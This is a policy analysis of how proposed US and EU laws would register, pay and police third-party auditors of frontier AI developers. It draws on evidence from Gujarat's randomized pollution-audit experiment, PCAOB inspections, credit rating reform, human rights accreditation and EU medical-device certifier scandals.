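According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registering in California provides contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of at most 500 words and a standard operating procedure, parts of which it may redact. The law requires the people on each audit to have the necessary skills between them, but the agency doesn't have to check this before registering an auditor. Every registered auditor must then display its state registration number in its advertising. The agency will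 state on its website that registration isn't an endorsement, but a hospital that sees the number in a brochure may never see that disclaimer.

SB 813 will probably be stricter, because applicants must submit evidence of competence for the agency to judge, but how strict depends on criteria the agency has yet to write. The Business Software Alliance, the software industry's trade group, complains in *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) that the law sets few objective minimum qualifications. The law requires no minimum experience, outside accreditation or independent validation of an applicant's methods, yet a state designation "can itself convey credibility to customers, courts, and the public".

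The Alliance represents companies that might face audits, including OpenAI, and would rather they assess their own systems. But it is right on this point. Federal recognition made ACICS, the college accreditor, look reliable long after its approvals had become a poor guide for students.

SB 813 also requires the agency to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology, and each company may watch for special treatment of its rivals. But all the companies would benefit from lenient criteria, because they might one day be audited themselves.

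Under the EU code, evaluators should have expertise in the risk they are testing for, but there is a large exception for companies that search for a qualified evaluator and can't appoint one. They may go ahead without one if they allow for the extra uncertainty. A company can also skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. The first exception is realistic in a field of a few hundred specialists, but a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could make little effort to find an evaluator.

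### Would a firm that tests nothing get through?

Suppose a firm does what Delve's accusers say its auditors did, and signs reports without testing anything.

A counterfeit auditor could join California's registry by filling in the form. A licensed accounting firm would face even fewer of the law's own rules, because AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its requirements on independence and reporting if they follow their profession's standards. The law also sends complaints about accountants to the state accountancy board. Accounting firms like those that signed SOC 2 reports for Delve's clients could benefit from this exemption.

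AB 1405 does include some protections against such a firm. An auditor must keep the documents behind its conclusions for ten years, so a counterfeit would have to fabricate them or risk having nothing to show an investigator. An auditor also may not stop employees from reporting misconduct to the state or punish them for doing so, and a counterfeit's employees would know that nobody had run any tests.

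Someone still has to complain. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, which has little reason to question a pass. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report, so outsiders couldn't compare several reports the way Delve's customers did.

The Illinois law would let such a firm audit a developer, but the deception would be harder to keep up. The auditor must describe its methods and the information it reviewed, list the people involved, and have its lead auditor sign the report. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. There are only a handful of large developers, so journalists and rivals could read every report, and an unknown firm that approved OpenAI would attract attention. A counterfeit auditor would be more likely to escape notice if the developer was less famous or if heavy redactions left little to read.

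The FRONTIER Act's licensing should keep out most firms of this kind. If one did get a license, the under secretary could order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" the earlier findings, though the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do it. The yearly audits have no such protection, so a firm that couldn't get a license could still audit the smaller developers.

The accord's published deadlines would not exclude a counterfeit auditor. The six signatories are probably too prominent to hire an obvious one, and at least some of them already work with established evaluators. But they set the deadline only four weeks ahead, so they will probably turn to firms they already know, which reduces the risk of a counterfeit but increases the risk of a friendly auditor.

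### Would a firm that fears losing its client?

TÜV SÜD, which certified the Brumadinho dam, employed real engineers and had a good reputation. As far as the public record shows, its client didn't own part of it or pay it extra for a favorable result. A similar firm with some AI specialists would qualify under the Illinois law. In California, it could easily register and would have a good chance of becoming an IVO.

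The Illinois rules, SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's rules for its yearly audit all bar developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result. This prevents an outright bonus for a pass, but an auditor on a fixed fee can still lose the client's future business by writing a critical report.

The bans on conflicts of interest vary in breadth. In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a "financial interest" in the other, but the law doesn't define the phrase. It clearly covers shares but may not cover a business partnership like the one between Anthropic and Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators. AB 1405 bars any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence. Accenture would have more trouble meeting that standard, unless it could use the exemption for accountants.

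Friendships and marriages are harder to regulate. The "other" relationships in AB 1405 could include them. Illinois requires the auditor's report to describe any conflicts of interest among the people involved, but doesn't automatically disqualify anyone whose spouse works for the developer.

AB 1405 also restricts movement between auditors and developers. A person who had material responsibility for a company's system can't help audit that system for 12 months after leaving the company. An earlier version of the bill would also have banned auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans job talks only while the person is working on the audit, so an auditor could apply to the developer soon after signing a favorable report.

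The FRONTIER Act goes furthest, since an IVO must show its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". If regulators took this literally, an IVO that earned all its income from three developers would fail, even if it didn't depend on any one of them. But developers retain the IVOs under the bill, which names no other source of income, so regulators would have to define independence more loosely or find another way to pay. Regulators must also require IVOs to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders, though a captured evaluator might well do this in good faith and find nothing wrong. A 2025 version of SB 813 had a similar rule, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)*.

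None of the American audit provisions requires a developer to explain why it replaced an auditor. In Illinois, the duty to publish begins when the developer receives the finished report. A developer that disliked how an audit was going could apparently engage in auditor shopping by ending the contract early, hiring another firm and publishing only the second firm's report.

The FRONTIER Act makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad result. A licensed IVO must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. If it learns that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it must report that within seven days. A developer could still pick a friendlier IVO for the next assessment, but the government would already have the critical report.

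### What a pass would mean

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, but lets the developer choose the thresholds. A company that keeps modest promises could therefore pass an audit that a company with more ambitious ones might fail.

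The same section forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An honest auditor could use this to examine the evidence behind a claim that a model is safe, while one that wanted to please its client could check only that the right documents existed. Both auditors might conclude that the developer had "substantially complied".

Readers would have trouble telling them apart because the developer chooses the redactions. The developer must describe and justify each redaction where it safely can, but DLA Piper finds no explicit right for state officials to see the full report. The developer can also make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking. These are reasonable precautions against leaks, but they could leave the auditor with few records for a later investigator to check.

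Officials could check more under the FRONTIER Act. They could read the full IVO report and its supporting material, and the under secretary could review redactions that looked too broad. The IVO would also have to describe any limits on its access, so readers would know if the developer had withheld something important.

Its assessments would address whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is a harder question than the Illinois audit answers. Suppose a model should bring $500 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model passes. At 10%, the expected harm is $1 trillion and the model fails. Honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about such a risk, so a captured IVO could choose a convenient estimate without writing anything plainly false.

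### Who can remove a bad auditor

Illinois lets the developer decide whether to replace an auditor that has missed a serious flaw. The auditor can keep working for any developer that will hire it.

California's agency can remove a registered auditor for breaking AB 1405, after giving the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Under SB 813, the agency must write procedures for suspending IVOs or ending their designation, and consider grounds such as conflicts of interest and false statements in audit reports. SB 813 doesn't list repeated failure to notice dangerous models as a ground, although that could count as conduct that calls an IVO's competence into question.

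The FRONTIER Act does address that failure. An IVO could lose its license for approving models that turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe, but it could keep the license if it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer ignored. This would give IVOs a self-interested reason to report problems in writing, which most of the other rules don't provide.

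The bill also protects licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they assess. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A decent argument for this protection is that a nonprofit with 50 employees could never pay for a disaster costing billions, and might refuse the work without it.

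But the protection makes leniency cheaper. The inspection firm in the earlier example expected to lose $300,000 by reporting a fault and $200,000 by letting it pass, given a 1% chance of disaster. If a disaster would also cost the firm $50 million in damages, its expected loss from silence rises to $700,000, and reporting the fault becomes the better choice. Immunity from lawsuits brings that figure back down to $200,000.

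The threat of losing a license could deter auditors from hiding a fault, as the threat of a lawsuit could, but without a disaster having to happen first. If a repeat assessment had a 5% chance of exposing the fault and ending $20 million of an auditor's future business, it would add $1 million to the expected cost of silence. This depends on the under secretary ordering repeat assessments, which the bill permits but doesn't require.

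A government that licenses evaluators can also misuse that power. If an IVO kept criticizing a favored company, an official could declare the IVO's methods obsolete, which is another ground for revocation. The bill requires Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, to report every year on whether IVOs are independent from the AI industry, but not from the administration.

The EU code has no procedure for removing evaluators, but the AI Act lets the European Commission run its own evaluations of a model and appoint independent experts to carry them out. Officials therefore don't have to rely on a weak evaluator's findings, although this doesn't stop the developer from hiring the same evaluator again.

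### The case for competing verifiers

Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, and its allies want governments to oversee a market of qualified private verifiers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter from one supporter, the philanthropic group Omidyar Network. Omidyar describes a "flexible, market-based and future-oriented" approach in which the state decides what outcomes it wants, such as safety and privacy, and accredited experts verify whether AI systems achieve them.

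The main argument for private verifiers is speed and expertise. AI changes faster than legislatures can write technical rules, and agencies struggle to hire people who could earn far more at an AI developer. Private verifiers could update their tests every few months while officials kept the goals fixed. The state would have to supervise a dozen verifiers, which is easier than testing every model itself.

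The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 813, objected to the planned standards commission, arguing that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. This objection gives some support to a market, which could have specialists in each field.

Having several verifiers also has advantages over having one. They might use different methods and catch different flaws. A sole verifier could charge high prices or build up a long backlog, as strict certifiers sometimes have. And if a government could choose only one verifier, capturing it would compromise the whole system.

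The objection is that verifiers would compete to please the developers, who hire them under these rules. Ratings agencies and Chilean car inspectors became more lenient when they faced new competitors. Supporters can reply that those markets lacked a regulator willing to shut down lenient firms, and that good supervision would make verifiers compete on price, speed and skill instead.

That reply works only if the state sets a standard that no verifier can lower, and California has removed most of that role from its law. The draft that Omidyar praised created a commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards. The August 24 amendments removed both the commission and its duty to develop the standards, as the Business Software Alliance noted with approval. Applicants for IVO designation still propose their own benchmarks and methods. Suppose a developer's safeguards stop 85% of attacks,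 and three designated IVOs require 95%, 90% and 80%. Even if all three are honest and competent, the developer can pass by hiring the third.

SB 813 gives developers another reason to want that pass. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit done to a standard identified under the law, though the audit doesn't settle the case. The Business Software Alliance fears that companies will feel forced to buy audits for their legal defense. Companies that did so would want a favorable report to show a judge, much as Delve's clients wanted one to show a customer.

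Reactions to the California laws were still fairly warm. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step toward a system with more required audits and would give businesses a clearer view of the available auditors. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement but called the laws a step in the right direction.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to the market that Fathom's allies describe, because it sets a goal for every IVO and allows the government to revoke licenses. It would also have the Government Accountability Office look for barriers to "a competitive and robust IVO market". But an IVO market for frontier AI would have very few customers. If three IVOs divided six developers equally, each would have two clients and would lose half its business if one left. With six IVOs, each would have one client and could lose all its business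 by offending it. Licensing more IVOs would therefore make each one more dependent on its clients, unless someone other than the developer assigned the work.

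## Which ways of paying, choosing and checking auditors have worked?

The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change who chose the factories' pollution auditors, who paid them and who checked their work, and left a comparison group of factories under the old rules.

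### How Gujarat's audits worked before

Since 1996, Gujarat's high court has required heavily polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

On paper, the system had several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

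The prices suggested that these safeguards weren't working. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, but plants paid about $480 on average, and some people in the industry said a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements. The regulator barely reviewed the reports because it didn't trust them. Industry then sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator wasn't following up on them.

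### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor it had to use. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced back-checks, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges weren't allowed to audit these plants, so they couldn't win clients by being lenient.

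In the second year, an auditor's fee also depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050, which kept the average at $900.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

For airborne particles, auditors working under the old rules reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, while the back-checks found that 59% were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. An auditor who invents a reading would probably choose one like that, because it passes without looking suspiciously good.

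Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new rules reduced that to about 5%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported more than twice as many particle readings just below the limit as the back-checks found.

The new rules also changed how individual audit firms behaved. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported violations more often at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come only from attracting more honest firms, and much of the dishonesty seems to have been a response to the old rules.

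About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Plants under the new rules polluted 28% less, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* from J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough that it could be due to chance. The size of the average effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the estimate by almost half, though the economists give good reasons to think those readings were real.

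The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when pollution was over ten times the limit. More accurate audits changed plants' behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

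Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, though they warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which part of the reform did the work?

The experiment can't show how much each part of the new rules mattered, because every plant under them got the whole package. There were too few plants to test each part separately.

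Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. With back-checks alone, plants would still look for lenient auditors, so auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency. With higher fees alone, auditors could pocket the extra money. With random assignment alone, auditors might still skip the tests if the fee didn't cover them.

The evidence about the accuracy bonus is weaker. In the first year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules fell from season to season, probably because plants were getting cleaner. It then jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, and the comparison group showed no similar jump. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but something else could have changed at the same time.

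The bonus probably wasn't the auditors' only motive, because faking a single audit still paid better than doing it properly. The economists estimated that doing the work properly cost about $520 more per audit than not measuring at all. An auditor in the top pay band would therefore keep $530 of its $1,050 fee, while one that skipped the work and fell into the bottom band would keep $700.

Auditors presumably also feared losing their certification or the next year's assignments, and back-checks made that threat more realistic. If each visit had a 20% chance of being back-checked, an auditor that made ten visits had an 89% chance of at least one back-check.

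### From an experiment to a law

Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL gives no figures on whether reports have stayed accurate since then. Duflo and colleagues had warned that results might weaken over a longer period, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

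India's national government has since gone in the same direction. Its Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require random assignment of registered auditors and bar them from auditing their relatives, business partners or own earlier work. But the rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. An auditor's listed tasks also include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company, so companies may keep some choice of auditor. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

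### What inspecting financial auditors achieved

The United States took a less drastic approach to the accountants who audit public companies. Companies still choose and pay them, but a 2002 law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check their work. The PCAOB decides which firms may audit public companies, and it can investigate and fine them. It inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *PCAOB International Inspections*.

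The effect of these inspections is hard to measure within the United States because they apply to every firm that audits public companies. But foreign companies also sell shares there, and some foreign governments have refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used those refusals to compare auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it couldn't.

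The auditors open to inspection reported more serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and gave more warnings that a client might go out of business. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. The two groups of auditors had looked alike before inspections began, which makes it more likely that the inspections caused the difference. But inspections were not randomly assigned, so countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways that affect their auditors.

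These measures of audit quality are also indirect. In Gujarat, someone measured the same chimney again, but Lamoreaux had to judge the audits by their results. One of his measures, whether the auditor warned of a client's possible collapse, is doubtful. Aobdia's *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* compared common measures with the faults that PCAOB inspectors had found in individual audits. Audits with such warnings tended to have more faults, perhaps because some auditors use the warning as a disclaimer. Several other common measures helped predict faults.

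An auditor could also respond to inspections by criticizing every client, which would look rigorous without being more accurate. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) tested for this. After inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of financial controls, the firm judged more clients' controls inadequate, and those judgments were generally correct. Audit fees also rose, which is consistent with auditors doing more work.

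Inspections also seem to improve audits that the PCAOB has no power over. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign auditors' clients that weren't listed in the United States. Those audits improved after the auditor's first inspection, and by more than they had under the threat of inspection alone. In Gujarat, by contrast, the same firms were honest at some plants and dishonest at others. The results differ perhaps because a large accounting firm uses the same procedures and training for all its clients, so improving these for every client is easier than improving them for one group.

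Auditors can also gain business from a good inspection. Audit Analytics' *The PCAOB’s Effect on Auditor Market Share* describes research finding that the average inspected foreign auditor's market share grew by 3.5% to 6.4% relative to uninspected rivals. Heavily criticized auditors did not gain market share.

Investors also respond to inspections of auditors. *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* finds that companies sold new shares at a larger discount when inspectors had found their auditors deficient. Shroff (2019), in *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, reports that companies raised extra outside funding equal to 1.4% of their assets after their auditor got a clean inspection report. The effect was larger in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors.

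*Insights into auditor public oversight boards* reports a survey of 170 inspectors in 20 countries, 78% of whom believed that auditors frequently changed their procedures in response to inspections. Inspectors are likely to believe that their own work makes a difference, but their answers fit the other evidence.

These studies are all less convincing than the Gujarat experiment, but they suggest that regular inspection can improve audits even when the client still chooses and pays the auditor, which the experiment couldn't test.

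### The rating board that never opened

After the financial crisis, the United States came close to stopping banks from choosing the agencies that rate the mortgage securities they sell. Senator Al Franken proposed that a board choose the agencies instead.

Congress put a weaker version into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. According to Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, the SEC had to study whether a public body or a self-regulatory organization could assign rating agencies to such securities. The SEC then had to set up the system unless it decided that an alternative would serve the public and investors better.

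In its December 2012 report, the SEC weighed three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing rule that helps rating agencies get data about a deal when the bank hasn't hired them, and other ways of paying for ratings. According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC recommended a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss them. It never created the assignment system. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that in March 2024 the three largest of the ten registered agencies still received 91% of the industry's revenue.

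One objection to the plan was that it would give officials too much power. In a comment published by the Center for Financial Stability, Lofchie saw the logic of an impartial process but was "extremely nervous" about a larger government role in deciding who rates what. Software that assigns agencies at random, as in Gujarat, would partly address this concern, but someone would still have to decide which agencies could take part and how much work each got. Gujarat's researchers gave audit firms work in proportion to their number of certified teams. A similar rule for ratings would probably still send most deals to the three largest agencies, although a bank could no longer choose among them.

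The agencies' accuracy would also be harder to check. A college can repeat a pollution reading within days, but a bond may take ten years to default. An agency that was sure of its share of assignments could cut its research budget, and it might go unnoticed until the next crisis. The plan would have needed a quicker check, such as having a second agency rate a random sample of the deals.

Nobody tried the board, so its history is little evidence of whether it would have worked. It does show how a reform can stall when the law lets the regulator look for something better first. Duflo and colleagues report that in 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to a milder change, charging for their ratings up front. An agency could then get paid without giving the bank the grade it wanted, but the bank could still choose a different agency for its next deal.

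### Should auditors earn more for finding faults?

Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, built a mathematical model of AI auditing in which paying auditors a bounty for each fault they find does not make them look harder.

In the model, careful auditing costs an auditor 1 unit more than careless auditing. A careful auditor catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time, and a careless one never does. Developers can tell which kind of auditor they have, but the government can't.

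Suppose the government pays a bounty of 2 units for each unsafe developer an auditor catches. If developers stayed unsafe, a careful auditor would make an average profit of 0.2 units (60% of 2, minus 1). But if the risk of getting caught is enough to deter developers, those with a careful auditor behave safely. The auditor then catches nobody and loses 1 unit, so it stops being careful, and developers go back to being unsafe. Bova et al., who call such bounties "adversarial incentives", find that larger bounties don't solve the problem.

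One proposal is to pay every auditor and take the money back from any that missed unsafe behavior it should have caught. With a payment of 1.2 units, a careful auditor whose developer behaves safely keeps 0.2 after costs, while a careless auditor whose developer is unsafe ends up with nothing. Under these "vigilant incentives", many, but not all, of the model's auditors become careful.

This depends heavily on the government finding out what auditors missed. If it discovered only 20% of the missed cases, a careless auditor would keep an average of 0.96 units, compared with 0.2 for a careful one. Careful work would pay better only if the payment were more than five times the extra cost of that work. Bova et al. acknowledge that governments would themselves need to monitor AI companies. They also assume that the government can force companies to use an auditor, and they have no data on real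 auditors.

Gujarat's bonus rewarded auditors for matching the back-checks, so an auditor could earn as much for correctly reporting a clean plant as for correctly reporting a dirty one. Auditors reported more pollution once the bonus began, even though it didn't depend on finding violations. A bounty for each violation would have paid them less and less as plants reduced their pollution. The experiment is therefore consistent with the warning drawn from the model, although it didn't test a bounty.

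A bounty also gives auditors a reason to exaggerate. Bova et al. worry that auditors might invent or inflate faults when companies are behaving well. A bonus based on back-checks should discourage that, because an invented violation wouldn't match the second reading.

Reputation can also work like a bounty. Bova et al. warn against ratings that give an auditor more trust for each unsafe company it catches. An auditor whose clients were all safe would gain no trust, however careful it was. It would be fairer to judge auditors by how often a second check confirms their findings, good or bad.

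### How strong is the evidence for each measure?

This ranking is about the quality of the evidence, so a measure near the bottom might still work well if someone tried it.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random assignment, pay from a central pool and back-checks, used together | A randomized experiment that measured both reports and pollution | Only two years, in one industry-heavy state |
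| 2 | Regular inspection by an independent board | Several studies of financial auditors that point the same way | No random assignment, and indirect measures of quality |
| 3 | A bonus for accuracy, on top of the first package | A jump in reported pollution when the bonus began | Other changes could explain the timing |
| 4 | Taking back pay after a missed fault | A mathematical model | No test on real auditors |
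| 5 | Random assignment or central pay alone | Economic reasoning | The experiment never separated them |

Bounties for finding faults don't belong on the list, because the only evidence about them here is a model in which they fail.

Gujarat's old system certified auditors, limited their number of clients, made rotation compulsory and threatened decertification, yet auditors still falsely passed 29% of readings. False reporting might have been worse without these rules, but they weren't enough while plants chose and paid their auditors and nobody repeated the measurements. Rotation may have done little more than send a plant to another auditor who also wanted to be hired again. Three former SEC chairmen urged Congress in 2002 to make rotation compulsory for US financial auditors, and Congress chose not to.

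## Which accreditations and public records have kept impostors out?

Gujarat certified its pollution auditors, and many of them still reported false readings. A certificate's reliability depends on who checks its holder afterwards and whether anyone can revoke it. The schemes that cover national human rights institutions, medical device certifiers and the companies that vouch for websites have all been tested in public.

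### Human rights institutions that grade one another

A national human rights institution is a public body, often called a commission or an ombudsman, that a state sets up to protect rights in its own country. It has to criticize the government that funds it. The Paris Principles, a 1993 UN standard, describe what it needs to do this, including a broad mandate written into law, a varied membership, independence and enough money.

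A government could easily create a human rights commission that it controls and present it abroad as independent. To prevent this, the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI), the institutions' own association, grades its members. Its accreditation committee is made up of representatives from institutions in Africa, the Americas, Asia Pacific and Europe, according to the Asia Pacific Forum's *Assisting members with international accreditation*. The UN's human rights office serves as the committee's secretariat. The committee reviews an institution when it first applies, every five years after that, and whenever a change in its circumstances may affect its compliance. It examines both the institution's founding law and its work.

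An A means full compliance with the Paris Principles and a B means partial compliance. A chart from GANHRI (2024) lists 91 institutions with an A and 27 with a B. The grade determines whether an institution can take part in the UN Human Rights Council in its own right.

An A rating means only that the committee's concerns are not serious enough to stop the institution from working effectively and independently. GANHRI's *After the session* acknowledges that no institution complies fully.

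The procedure is still much stricter than the one for UN consultative status, which nobody reviews in this way once a group has it. The committee publishes its reports, with a reason for each concern. An institution has 28 days to challenge a recommendation with GANHRI's governing board, the Bureau. No Bureau member can start a challenge on an institution's behalf, and a challenge fails unless at least one member supports it in writing within 20 days. A friendly government or institution therefore can't quietly stop a downgrade.

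But losing an A can take a long time. The committee usually postpones its decision before recommending a downgrade, in most cases for up to two years. The institution then keeps its A for another year while it has a chance to fix the problems. If a government takes control of its commission just after a review, the commission could have an A for another eight years, provided nobody starts a special review and it keeps its grade while the committee postpones.

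For example, the committee put off renewing the Indian commission's A status in 2023 and again in 2024. It recommended a downgrade in 2025, and even then India had another year to respond.

Special reviews are supposed to be faster, but they depend on the committee deciding to start one. At its session in February and March 2023, the committee decided to open special reviews of Myanmar's and Russia's institutions (GANHRI, 2023), about two years after Myanmar's army seized power and one year after Russia invaded Ukraine.

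A gap in the rules may explain part of the delay over Myanmar, whose commission had a B grade. Under the rule described in a 2013 United Nations report, only institutions with an A could face a special review. GANHRI's members closed the gap in March 2023 by making institutions with either grade subject to special review or suspension. They also let the committee recommend removing an institution's status altogether, according to GANHRI (2023).

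Grades do sometimes change. Burundi's commission underwent a special review in 2016, fell to a B in 2018 and regained its A in 2021. But GANHRI has no equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks, so it is hard to tell how often the committee gets a grade wrong. The committee's members also have a reason to be lenient with other institutions, since their own come up for review every five years.

### Breast implants with the wrong silicone

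In the European Union, a company needs a certificate from a notified body to sell a medium- or high-risk medical device. A notified body is a public or private certifier that a national government has designated. The company chooses and pays its certifier, and one certificate is enough for the whole EU market. With several dozen certifiers to choose from, companies have ample opportunity for auditor shopping.

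Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, had approval to make breast implants with medical silicone but secretly filled many of them with industrial silicone. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) estimates that up to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP's implants. The fraud came to light in 2010, after doctors reported an unusual number of ruptures. Scientific advisers to the Commission later found no convincing reason to remove intact implants.

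PIP's certifier was TÜV Rheinland, a separate company from TÜV SÜD. The Commission blames the late discovery on a lack of laboratory tests and on certifiers' habit of announcing every audit in advance. A company that knows when auditors are coming can hide the wrong silicone. Certifiers had the legal power to visit unannounced but had never used it.

French health inspectors had an earlier chance to catch PIP. In June 2001, they found many breaches of the rules, according to the French medicines regulator (ANSM, 2020). PIP's answers satisfied them, and samples of its product passed tests. The inspectors scheduled no further visits for the next few years, while TÜV Rheinland carried out the routine checks. Nobody knows exactly when PIP began using industrial silicone, so the samples may have been genuine.

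TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* says that French criminal courts considered the company a victim of the fraud. It also cites a 2017 ruling by the EU's top court that certifiers have no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. Mezher (2017) notes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that this judgment dealt more with what certifiers must do than with whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. If the ruling describes the law correctly, a certifier could do everything the law generally required and still miss the fraud.

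### A fake hip on offer

PIP had deceived its certifier, but in 2012 the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tested whether certifiers would approve a device whose own paperwork showed it was dangerous. Undercover reporters invented an artificial hip based on a model that its maker had recalled worldwide. Their file stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal in the body. They presented it to 14 certifiers in five countries and asked for quotes.

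The journal's press release, *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (Medical Xpress, 2012), reports that the design passed as acceptable for patients across Europe, but doesn't give the number of certifiers that would have approved it. Prices ran from €2,750 to €50,000, and certifiers also competed on speed and on the success rates they promised. One in Hungary said its clients rarely, "if ever", failed. EVPU, in Slovakia, offered to "cross the line" by giving the applicant advice, which the rules forbade.

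### What happened when outsiders inspected the certifiers

After the PIP scandal, the Commission asked governments to reassess the certifiers they had designated. By the end of 2012, nearly all the governments had done so and confirmed the designations, although at least eight demanded corrections or limited what a certifier could do.

Joint teams began inspecting certifiers in early 2013. Each team included the national authority, experts from other countries and Commission staff. By May 2014 they had covered 22 of the 23 countries with certifiers, and they found between five and 20 faults at every certifier they inspected. In about half the countries, at least one fault was major. Certifiers often lacked evidence that their staff had the right qualifications, or had reviewed manufacturers' clinical evidence superficially. Only five of the 22 certifiers inspected in the first year had ever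 carried out a surprise audit. Another 14 had the right to do so in their contracts or terms but had not used it.

The joint teams may have looked harder than the national authorities did, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. But a government that designated a certifier will find it awkward to admit that it chose badly, and inspectors from other countries don't have that problem.

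Sources differ on how many certifiers lost their designation as a result. Maxwell (2013), in *Notified bodies dropping like flies*, found that authorities had sanctioned at least five of the first 12 they inspected jointly. Three, including Lithuania's only certifier, had lost their designation for general medical devices, a fourth had been suspended, and the fifth, EVPU, had lost its designation for active implants, such as pacemakers. The president of the certifiers' association counted at least two removals, two suspensions and two voluntary withdrawals. The Commission's 2014 report mentions only one complete removal, perhaps because the others had lost only part of their designation.

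Others left before anyone inspected them. MedTech Europe's *Notified Bodies (NBs)* (2018) counts 87 certifiers in 2012 and 59 in 2018, a fall of about a third. The director of the certifiers' association told Clinica's *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out* (2015) that some couldn't meet the new rules, some withdrew after an inspection, and others merged. Some of those that left probably expected to fail, but given this mix of reasons, the fall isn't a count of bad certifiers.

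Maxwell reports that the public database did not show some partial suspensions, such as a ban on taking new clients. A manufacturer could check that its certifier was still listed without learning that authorities had restricted the certifier's work.

Complete removal has the opposite drawback. It is very visible, and it hurts companies that did nothing wrong, because all the affected certificates become invalid and the manufacturers have to find another certifier before they can sell new batches.

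### The price of stricter checks

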